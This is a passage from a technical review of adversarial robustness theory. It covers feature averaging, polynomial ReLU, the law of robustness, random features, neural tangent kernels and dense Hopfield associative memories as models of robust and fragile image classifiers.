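Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, remove this limit by assuming that the cluster centres, rather than the individual examples, are nearly orthogonal. The training set can then be any size, and the result covers new inputs as well as training examples. They prove that a trained network of any width is accurate on new inputs, so the extra parameters do not cause harmful overfitting, but that it is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even though a robust network exists. The implicit bias that keeps the network accurate on clean inputs therefore also leads to its vulnerability.

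These two papers show that training produces a fragile network, but they don't describe its neurons. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under ordinary gradient descent, each positive neuron comes to point along the average of the positive cluster centres, and each negative neuron along the average of the negative ones. The network's robust radius is then smaller than the best possible by a factor of about √K, where K is the number of clusters, so with 100 clusters it is about ten times smaller. The proof fixes the output weights and starts from very small incoming weights. It also requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as K¹⁰, which would mean billions of dimensions for ten clusters. This requirement is probably much stricter than necessary, since Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

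This vulnerability arises because training combines the clusters, which the network doesn't need to keep apart to fit the labels. Superposition isn't the cause, since the clusters are at right angles and the network has enough dimensions to represent each one separately.

If that is the cause, more detailed labels should help. Li and colleagues prove that training on cluster labels, then combining the predictions into two classes, produces a network whose neurons each follow one cluster and whose robust radius is of the best possible order. They also construct a fragile network that predicts every cluster correctly, so the robustness depends on the implicit bias of training as well as the labels.

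They tested the prediction on photographs by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. ResNet-18 networks trained on all ten labels resisted L2 PGD better on the two-group task than networks trained on two labels, and the same happened when the task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They also attached a small two-layer network to a pretrained ResNet-18 and found that the small network averaged features when trained on two labels but not when trained on ten. This shows that a network's last layers can average features from real photographs, but not that earlier layers do the same or that averaging explains the vulnerability of ordinary ten-class networks.

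### Changing only the activation function

Min and Vidal keep the labels and change the activation function instead. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, raises the output of the ReLU to a power p:

$$f_p(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}}$$

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU network without constants. For an input of length 1, each neuron's output equals ReLU(w_j·x) multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w_j and x, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron at a cosine of 0.9 keeps 81% of its ReLU output when p = 3, while one at 0.1 keeps only 1%. Neurons therefore respond mainly to inputs close to their own direction. (Some memory models rely on a similar use of powers.)

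The power affects training most at the start. When the initial weights are very small, training has two phases. The neurons first rotate while staying small, and then grow in roughly the directions they have reached. During the first phase, a neuron with a positive output weight turns toward

$$\sum_{k\,:\,\mu_k\cdot w>0} y_k\;p\,\cos(\mu_k,w)^{p-1}\,\mu_k$$

where y_k is the label of cluster k. Suppose the neuron has a cosine of 0.6 with one positive centre and 0.3 with another, and no other cluster activates it. With p = 1, the pull toward the two centres is equally strong. The neuron started out leaning toward the first centre by two to one, so an equal pull makes it more even, and it moves toward the average. With p = 3, the pulls are proportional to 0.36 and 0.09, a ratio of four to one, so the neuron's initial preference grows until it points at the first centre alone. With p = 2, the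 pulls have the same two-to-one ratio as the neuron's direction, so the balance between the centres doesn't change. This fits Min and Vidal's theorem about the first phase, in which neurons near the class average stay there when p = 1 and cannot come closer to it when p is at least 3.

Once each cluster has its own neuron, the power p also weakens the attack. In the example with 100 clusters, the perturbation of length 0.12 raised μ_k·x to 0.012 for each of the 50 negative clusters. With p = 3, these clusters together contribute 50 × 0.012³, which is less than 0.0001, while the correct cluster still contributes 0.988³, or about 0.96. Min and Vidal prove that a network like this resists perturbations of length up to about 0.71 for any number of clusters K, compared with 1/√K for the averaging network.

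In 2024 they conjectured, but did not prove, that full training leads to these two networks. Li and colleagues then proved the part about ordinary ReLU in a slightly different setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds a classifier with the best possible L2 robustness on this kind of data, without adversarial examples in training.

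This is unusually good evidence for how a design choice affects robustness, because researchers can change p while keeping the data, loss and training algorithm the same. The theory also predicts which way the neurons will turn, and researchers can check this by measuring angles. In a simulation with ten clusters, the important neurons pointed along the two class averages when p = 1 and along the ten individual cluster centres when p = 3. The network with p = 3 was much more robust to PGD.

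The link is weaker on real images. Min and Vidal trained pReLU networks to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits and found that a higher p gave more robustness to L∞ attacks and slightly better clean accuracy. If each digit were a cluster, the theory would suggest that neurons learn individual digits, but they did not. The hidden activations varied along more dimensions than with ordinary ReLU, and Min and Vidal conjecture that this explains the gain. Gradient masking could also have contributed, because the attack used gradients and a high p makes the activation function very flat near zero. But pReLU networks that classified all ten digits were more robust under several kinds of attack, so masking is less likely to explain the whole gain.

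The result doesn't explain why smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU sometimes help deep networks. Both are nearly linear for large inputs, so they do not favour closely aligned neurons the way a cubic function does. Training also becomes harder as p grows, because nearly all outputs and gradients approach zero.

### The law of robustness

In the cluster model, adding neurons did not make the trained network robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, approach size differently, by asking how many parameters a smooth fit requires, whatever the training algorithm. Suppose there are n training examples with d input values each, and a model with N parameters. Their law of robustness rests on three assumptions:

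- The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs have this property, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere.
- The labels contain noise that no function of the input can predict. On average it has variance σ² > 0.

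If the model's squared error on the training data is below the noise level by at least ϵ, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. (This ϵ is a margin of error, not a perturbation budget.)

The proof first considers a single function f with Lipschitz constant L that must fit random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, f cannot be close to +1 on a large share of the inputs and close to −1 on another large share, so at least one of these two regions has probability of about e^(−d/L²) or less. The chance that f fits all n examples is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with N parameters can represent roughly e^N noticeably different functions, so N must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data.

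CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million. A fit with a Lipschitz constant near 1 would need on the order of 150 million parameters, compared with about 50,000 for an arbitrary fit. But the 150 million figure applies to inputs rescaled to a typical length of 1, where such a function resists perturbations about as large as the image itself.

The usual budgets are much smaller. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, a photograph typically lies 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14, from the average image. An L2 budget of 0.5 is about 4% of that distance. A function that fits labels of +1 and −1 can resist perturbations of this size with a Lipschitz constant of about 28 on the rescaled inputs, which requires only about 150 million/28², or 200,000, parameters. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 1.74, and resisting every perturbation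 of that length would require about 2.4 million parameters. These estimates ignore constants and logarithms, but common networks exceed them by so much that the law probably doesn't explain why those networks remain vulnerable.

Bubeck and Sellke are cautious about applying the law to real images. The number of pixels may overstate the effective dimension of the data, the noise level is hard to interpret, and their Lipschitz constant is defined for L2 changes, while most experiments use L∞. For handwritten digits, they guess that the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, which gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, which Bubeck and Sellke call highly speculative.

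The required number of parameters also depends heavily on the isoperimetry assumption. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves a version for inputs that vary more widely than isoperimetry allows. The original rate still holds when the model's complexity, which is at least as large as its number of parameters, is no more than 61n. For larger models the bound weakens, in the worst case to about n√d/N. Under that worst-case bound, a Lipschitz constant near 1 on CIFAR-10 would require about 2.8 million parameters instead of 150 million. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption and obtain a lower bound of order n^(1/d), which does not depend on the number of parameters. With 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound is almost uninformative for image classifiers.

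### Why a smooth fit may still be useless

The law concerns the training data, and a smooth fit to that data may be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that roughly nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit by constructing a model that places a small bump at each training input, with height equal to the input's label. This model only memorizes its examples. Under their assumptions the inputs are far apart, so a new input usually lies outside every bump and the model outputs zero.

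Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the law and robust generalization a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up with a simple observation. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length ρ can change its output by at most Lρ. When its squared error on clean training data is R, its average squared error on attacked training data is therefore at most (√R + Lρ)². No function can have an expected error below the noise level σ² on new data, so

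$$\text{robust generalization gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

where the gap is in squared error, not accuracy. For example, with σ² = 0.25, R = 0.16 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.45², or about 0.05. A smoother function has a larger guaranteed gap, because it also fits the noise at perturbed training points. This matches the pattern that Kim and colleagues found in deep networks.

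More and colleagues then use this inequality to derive lower bounds on L. Across all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is of order n^(1/d), as in the work of Wu, Huang and Zhang. When they consider only functions with small average losses under attack, the bound also depends on ρ. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters, so the paper connects smoothness to robust generalization but does not explain the role of network size.

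### When extra parameters hurt

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) calculates how adding neurons, with the amount of training data fixed, affects robust error on new data in a random-features model. This is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights keep their random starting values, so training sets only the output weights. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is a linear function plus noise, and adversarial training uses L2 perturbations of length ε.

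Without an attacker, the error on new data follows the double-descent pattern and is lowest for an infinitely wide model. With three examples per dimension, no noise and an attack budget of up to 0.5, robust error is instead lowest at a finite number of parameters, somewhat above the number of examples, and then rises as the model grows. Hassani and Javanmard also plot a case, with a budget of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, where robust error rises with every added parameter.

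When the attack budget ε is 1 or more, robust error first rises with model size and later falls, but it always stays above the error of a model that predicts zero for every input. These budgets are large compared with the target function, whose weights have length 1, so the attacker can add more error than the model's predictions remove.

This is consistent with the law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level. A model that always predicts zero, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of zero and needs no parameters, but it doesn't fit the data that closely. Hassani and Javanmard make the same point about small models in general, which can be smooth because they leave some training error. Adversarial training may favour such models, since it trades accuracy on the original examples for accuracy around them. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training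 at the noise level would avoid the need for a large model, and cite the success of early stopping in adversarial training.

The law also gives only a minimum, and a model above it need not be robust. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, prove this for random features after ordinary training. They measure sensitivity at a test input z as ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖, and this should stay near a constant in a robust model. In their setting it grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), where n is the number of training examples, however many neurons the model has. With 64 times as many examples, this lower bound doubles.

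The theorem assumes that the activation function's slope does not average to zero over Gaussian inputs. Even functions, which give the same output for x and −x, fail this condition because their slopes at x and −x cancel. In experiments on synthetic data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, random-features models were much less sensitive with x² than with tanh. Here too, changing the activation function reduced sensitivity in a way that adding width could not, though few people build image classifiers with even activation functions.

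These results are compatible with the measured gains from width in deep networks, because training a deep network also changes its hidden layers. Random features isolate the effect of the number of parameters by removing feature learning, but feature learning may be one of the main ways a wider network benefits.

### The neural tangent kernel

Networks can also behave as if their features were fixed when every layer trains. This happens when a network is very wide and each weight barely moves, which is called the kernel regime. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares how two inputs respond to a change in the weights θ:

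$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

If the network takes a small training step on x′, its output at x changes in proportion to Θ(x, x′). In an infinitely wide network with suitable initialization and a very small learning rate, Θ stays constant, so researchers can calculate the result of training in advance. For squared error and an average starting output of zero, it is

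$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

where X contains the training inputs and Y their labels. For example, if the only training input x₁ has label 1, Θ(x₁, x₁) = 2 and Θ(x, x₁) = 1, then the output at x is 0.5. The kernel depends on design parameters such as depth and activation function, but not on the trained weights.

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) uses the formula to compute single-step gradient attacks from the architecture and the training data, without the trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attacks on wide two-layer networks trained to recognize handwritten digits or to distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10. The kernel's gradients closely matched the networks' gradients throughout training. The kernel attacks reduced accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and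 both eventually reduced it to 0%.

In this regime, the architecture and data determine a network's weaknesses before training starts. This is another explanation for why attacks transfer, since two networks with the same architecture and data have nearly the same kernel even if their starting weights differ.

The kernel also splits the trained function into parts, one for each eigenvector of Θ(X, X), and training fits the parts with the largest eigenvalues first. Tsilivis and Kempe found that these early parts tended to be robust, while many later ones were fragile features. This is direct evidence that these models use fragile features. Removing the fragile parts did not produce a model that was both accurate and robust, so ordinary training had not learned enough robust features to replace them.

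Bombari and colleagues also analyse a model based on the NTK of a two-layer network. With an even activation function, its sensitivity is of order √(nd/N), which matches the law of robustness. This model therefore becomes robust once it has about nd parameters, whereas a random features model never does under the conditions above. The effect of adding parameters thus depends on which weights are trained and on the activation function.

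### What changes when networks learn features

Practical networks usually leave the kernel regime. Their weights move far enough during training to change the gradients, and therefore the kernel, so the initial kernel no longer determines the trained function. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked these changes in a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, comparing ordinary training with adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255.

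In both cases the kernel changed direction quickly at first and then slowed down. Under adversarial training it moved further from its starting point but settled much earlier. Its norm grew far less, ending orders of magnitude smaller than after ordinary training. A larger share of the kernel lay in its top 20 eigenvalues, which in the fixed-kernel experiments belonged mostly to robust features. This suggests that adversarial training makes a network robust partly by learning new features early and relying more on the robust ones, though the measurements do not show that these kernel changes cause the robustness.

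Feature learning doesn't guarantee robustness either. Frei and colleagues study networks outside the kernel regime, whose neurons can turn toward individual clusters, and prove that ordinary ReLU training still reaches a fragile solution. In Min and Vidal's experiments, the activation function changes which way the neurons turn. In the kernel regime the neurons would hardly turn, so any benefit from a higher p would have to come from the change it makes to the kernel.

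## Associative memories as readable stand-ins

Min and Vidal could tell what each neuron in their simulations had learned because they had chosen the cluster centres themselves. With an associative memory, researchers can often see what the model has learned without knowing the answer in advance. The model stores a set of patterns and moves a damaged or incomplete input toward one of them. If the inputs are images, researchers can display the stored patterns as images too.

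### How a Hopfield network recalls a pattern

The best-known associative memory is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Its state x is a list of N numbers, each 1 or −1, and it stores K patterns ξ¹, …, ξᴷ of the same kind. The overlap ξ·x/N is 1 if the state matches a pattern exactly and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Apart from constants, the energy of a state is

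$$E(x)=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}(\xi^{\mu}\cdot x)^2$$

so states that closely match a stored pattern have low energy. The network updates one number at a time, choosing whichever value gives the lower energy, until no single change lowers it further. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, gives an example with 18 random patterns and 400 neurons. Flipping 28% of the entries in one pattern reduced its overlap to 0.44, and the updates then restored it exactly.

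Recall fails when the network stores too many patterns, because many weak matches can together outweigh one strong match. For random patterns, the limit is about 0.14N. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, raised the limit by replacing the square with a steeper function F:

$$E(x)=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}F(\xi^{\mu}\cdot x),\qquad F(z)=z^n$$

With n = 2, this is the original network. It is called a dense associative memory when n is larger, because it can then store many more patterns in the same number of neurons. With 100 neurons, the network can in theory recall at most about 11 random patterns without errors at n = 2, 360 at n = 3 and 7,240 at n = 4.

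If an input has an overlap of 0.9 with one stored pattern and 0.8 with another, the first contributes (0.9/0.8)ⁿ times as much to the energy as the second. This ratio is 1.27 at n = 2, so both patterns matter about equally, but it is about 10.5 at n = 20, so the closer pattern dominates.

### From shared features to whole prototypes

To classify handwritten digits, Krotov and Hopfield gave each stored pattern 784 entries for the pixels and ten for the possible digits. The image fixes the pixel part of the state, and the network updates the ten digit entries once. They show that this is approximately the same as a network with one hidden layer:

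$$c_\alpha=g\Big(\sum_{\mu}\xi^{\mu}_{\alpha}\,f(\xi^{\mu}\cdot v)\Big),\qquad f=F'$$

Here v is the image, c_α is the score for digit α, ξ^μ_α is the effect of pattern μ on that score, and g is the tanh function. The pixel part of each stored pattern therefore serves as the incoming weights of one hidden neuron. For classification, F is zero when z is negative. Its derivative f has a power one lower than F, so n = 2 corresponds to an ordinary ReLU and n = 3 to a squared one. (The polynomial ReLU of Min and Vidal is similar, with p = n − 1, but also divides by a power of the weights' length.)

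Raising the power n gives the hidden neurons whose stored patterns best match the image more influence relative to the others. Suppose five stored patterns support the wrong digit and each has an overlap of 0.8 with the image, while one supports the right digit and has an overlap of 0.9. If all six have output weights of equal size, the wrong digit wins at n = 2 by 4.0 to 0.9. At n = 20, the closest pattern has 9.4 times the effect of each of the others, so the right digit wins by nearly two to one.

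With a low power, training can spread the information about a digit over many patterns, each a feature that several digits share. With a high power, one pattern largely determines the answer, so it has to represent most of a digit by itself. Krotov and Hopfield call such a pattern a prototype.

This change was visible in networks with 2,000 stored patterns trained on MNIST. At n = 2 and n = 3, the patterns did not look like digits, and most supported three to five digits. At n = 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of digits, and more than 40% supported only one digit. For over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other pattern contributed less than 90% as much as the strongest one. The prototypes were not copies of training images, so the network had not simply memorized examples.

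Recognizing a prototype provides only limited interpretability. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) describes the weights of these classifiers as only "mildly interpretable". For digits, though, researchers can see directly how the design parameter n changes what a network learns, which is rarely possible in a deep network.

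### Attacks at low and high powers

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, then tested whether prototypes also make a network more robust. They trained networks with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30, whose error rates on clean test images were all between 1.4% and 1.8%. Starting from each test image, they followed the gradient toward the network's second-choice digit until the image just crossed the decision boundary.

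At n = 2 and n = 3, the altered images looked like the originals with a little speckled noise. At n = 30, they looked like two digits merged, or the original digit with a faint second digit over it.

Images made against the n = 2 network also fooled the n = 3 network, and vice versa, but the n = 30 network classified about 97% of these images correctly. Images made against the n = 30 network fooled the low-power networks. Krotov and Hopfield do not count this as a weakness, because those images contain visible parts of both digits and people should find them ambiguous too.

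In another experiment, they started from random noise and changed it until a network classified it as a particular digit with high confidence. The images made with the n = 2 network still looked like noise, although that network classified them with 98.5% confidence. The networks with n = 20 and n = 30 gave the same images a confidence of about 10%, which is chance level for ten digits. The images made with these two networks looked like plausible digits.

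These results are good evidence that a high power changes what the network responds to, but weaker evidence about its robust accuracy. The experiments set no perturbation budget, and each network misclassified about 99% of the images made against it. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) notes that the high-power networks resisted only attacks transferred from other networks. The attack follows a gradient toward one chosen digit and does not look for the smallest change that would fool the network, so the n = 30 network might have adversarial examples much closer to the original images than the ones it found.

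The transfer test is also fairly easy to pass. Each image lies just beyond the decision boundary of the network it was made against, so another network with a slightly different boundary could classify it correctly. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), says that the claims about robustness and human-like perception lack empirical support. That seems right about human perception, since Krotov and Hopfield report no experiment with human observers, but the transfer results are some evidence of robustness.

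The effect of n is also confounded with that of m, a parameter of the training loss. The networks were trained to minimize the sum of (c_α − t_α)^{2m}, where t_α is the target score. In the 2016 experiments, Krotov and Hopfield set m to between 2 and 4 for small n but to about 30 for n = 20 and n = 30. They explain that a larger m concentrates training on the examples the network gets most wrong and pushes the decision boundary away from examples that are barely correct. A larger m could therefore improve robustness whatever the value of n. The 2017 networks used the same form of loss, so some of the benefit credited to n may come from m.

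Krotov and Hopfield also tried higher-power activation functions in ordinary deep networks. These networks resisted attacks better than ReLU networks but worse than the dense associative memories. Krotov and Hopfield conclude that other parts of their training method also matter. Dehghani likewise warns against assuming that any network with a high-power activation function is robust.

### A teacher, a student and a formula for robustness

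*Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) derives robustness in a simpler problem. A "teacher" network has one pattern ξ*, with N entries of 1 or −1, and generates M noisy examples of it. A "student" network has to work out ξ* from the examples alone. The student is a dense associative memory that stores the examples as its patterns, and its state is its current guess. In the analogy with a trained classifier, the stored examples correspond to the weights and the guess to the input.

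The robustness calculation uses a teacher with n = 2 and a student with a higher, even n. The examples are so noisy that each one has almost no overlap with ξ*, though together they still identify it. The attacker starts from the correct answer and replaces a share ε of its entries with the corresponding entries of one stored example, so ε is a share of entries rather than a limit on pixel changes. About half of the replaced entries were already the same, so the attack changes only about ε/2 of all entries.

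After the attack, the guess has an overlap of about 1 − ε with ξ* and about ε with the chosen example. The student returns to ξ* if

$$\varepsilon^{\,n-1}<\eta\alpha\,(1-\varepsilon)^{\,n-1},\qquad \alpha=\frac{M\,(n/2+1)!}{N^{n/2}}$$

The left side is the pull toward the single example, and the right side is the combined pull of all the examples toward ξ*. The number α measures how many examples there are, and η depends on how noisy they are. Solving for ε gives the largest attack that the student can withstand:

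$$\varepsilon^{*}=\frac{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}{1+(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}$$

For n = 4, N = 1,024 and η = 1, α is 1 with about 175,000 examples, and the student withstands attacks that replace up to half of the entries. With eight times as many examples, the limit rises to two thirds. Simulations with these values of n, N and η agreed well with the formula when the attacker used a typical example, and roughly when the attacker used the example most similar to ξ*. Replacing the same number of entries at random is far less effective because it does not move the guess toward any stored example.

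### What the formula says about parameter count

A student with more stored examples has more parameters, because the examples correspond to weights, and it is more robust according to the formula. All the examples together support the right answer, while the attack uses only one of them, so adding examples makes the attack relatively weaker. Thériault and Tantari suggest that larger deep networks may often be more robust for the same reason. That would require attacks on deep networks to exploit only a few weights, which they say still needs to be investigated.

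The formula can't show whether extra parameters or extra data improve robustness, because every new parameter in this model is also a new training example. In a deep network, researchers can change the two separately, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that both affect robustness. The model also has only one pattern, so an attack can stop the student from recovering it but can't make the student confuse one class with another. Thériault and Tantari acknowledge that studying misclassification properly would require a teacher with at least two patterns.

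Their model explains more clearly why prototypes help. A student that settles on a single example has the wrong answer when the examples are very noisy. With little noise, each example closely resembles ξ*, so settling on one is almost the same as finding ξ*. An attacker gains little by pushing the student toward a stored pattern if that pattern is a good answer.

On this account, robustness depends on what the stored patterns represent, and a high power helps mainly because it leads training to form prototypes. The formula itself gives no reason to prefer a high power. With ηα fixed at 8, ε* falls from 0.67 at n = 4 to 0.53 at n = 20, and a student with a higher power needs far more examples to reach the same α.

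Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, also derives a limit on corruption that becomes stricter as n rises. The attacker corrupts a share ρ of the neurons during every full round of updates. When the network stores few patterns relative to its capacity, the theorem guarantees recall if ρ is below about 1/(2n), which is 25% at n = 2 and 2.5% at n = 20. Gaikwad describes the bound as conservative, so it does not show that networks with a higher n tolerate less corruption.

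The guarantee also seems weaker than it sounds. In the proof sketch, the network corrects a fraction a of its errors in each round while the attacker adds ρN new ones, so the number of errors can settle at ρN/a instead of falling to zero. The theorem's condition, ρ < a/2, only keeps that number below half of the neurons, the level at which the state has no overlap with the stored pattern.

### How far these models resemble deep networks

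Thériault (2024/2025), in the doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, defends simple models by comparing them to a model bridge built from ice cream sticks, which can give a rough idea of how a real bridge behaves. Dense associative memories are attractive because they can be vulnerable or robust, depending on n, and are simple enough to analyse. But a model bridge is informative because similar forces act on the real one, and none of these studies shows that a deep image classifier reaches its answers by comparing an input with stored patterns.

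The data are also much simpler than photographs. MNIST digits are centred, and two images of the same digit often share many pixels, so a single prototype can match many of them. A truck can appear at many angles and against many backgrounds, so a pixel prototype would match few of those images. In a deep network, prototypes would have to form in later layers, and an attacker could exploit the layers before them. Krotov and Hopfield used fully connected networks with one hidden layer and left convolutional versions to future work.

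More recent models use natural images, but their tests don't measure how well the models classify images under adversarial attack. *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (2026) reports that a convolutional memory reconstructed attacked images more accurately than two other kinds of memory model, but good reconstruction does not guarantee a correct label. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) found that the prototypes retrieved for CIFAR-10 images stayed similar when the images were noisy or partly covered, though neither change is an adversarial attack.

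Most deep networks have no setting that corresponds exactly to n. The closest may be the sharpness of attention in a transformer. Dehghani shows that if F is exponential and the state can take any real values, one update of the memory is

$$x_{\text{new}}=\sum_{\mu}p_\mu\,\xi^{\mu},\qquad p_\mu=\frac{e^{\beta\,\xi^{\mu}\cdot x}}{\sum_{\nu}e^{\beta\,\xi^{\nu}\cdot x}}$$

This is the same calculation as attention when the stored patterns are both compared with the input and combined to form the output. Increasing β has a similar effect to increasing n. At β = 24, if the products ξ·x for two patterns are 0.9 and 0.8, the closer pattern gets about 11 times the weight of the other. But a transformer normally learns separate versions of the patterns for comparing and combining, and it passes the result through many different layers instead of repeating one update until it settles. Sharper attention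 would therefore not necessarily produce prototypes.

Another result in Thériault's thesis could help separate the effects of parameters and data. In a related dense associative memory, the weights learned by a small model are a saddle point of a larger model's loss, where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Researchers can therefore train a small model, add stored patterns to it and continue training from the same point. Thériault used this to speed up training. Measuring robustness after each addition, with the training data held fixed, would show whether extra parameters alone improve it.
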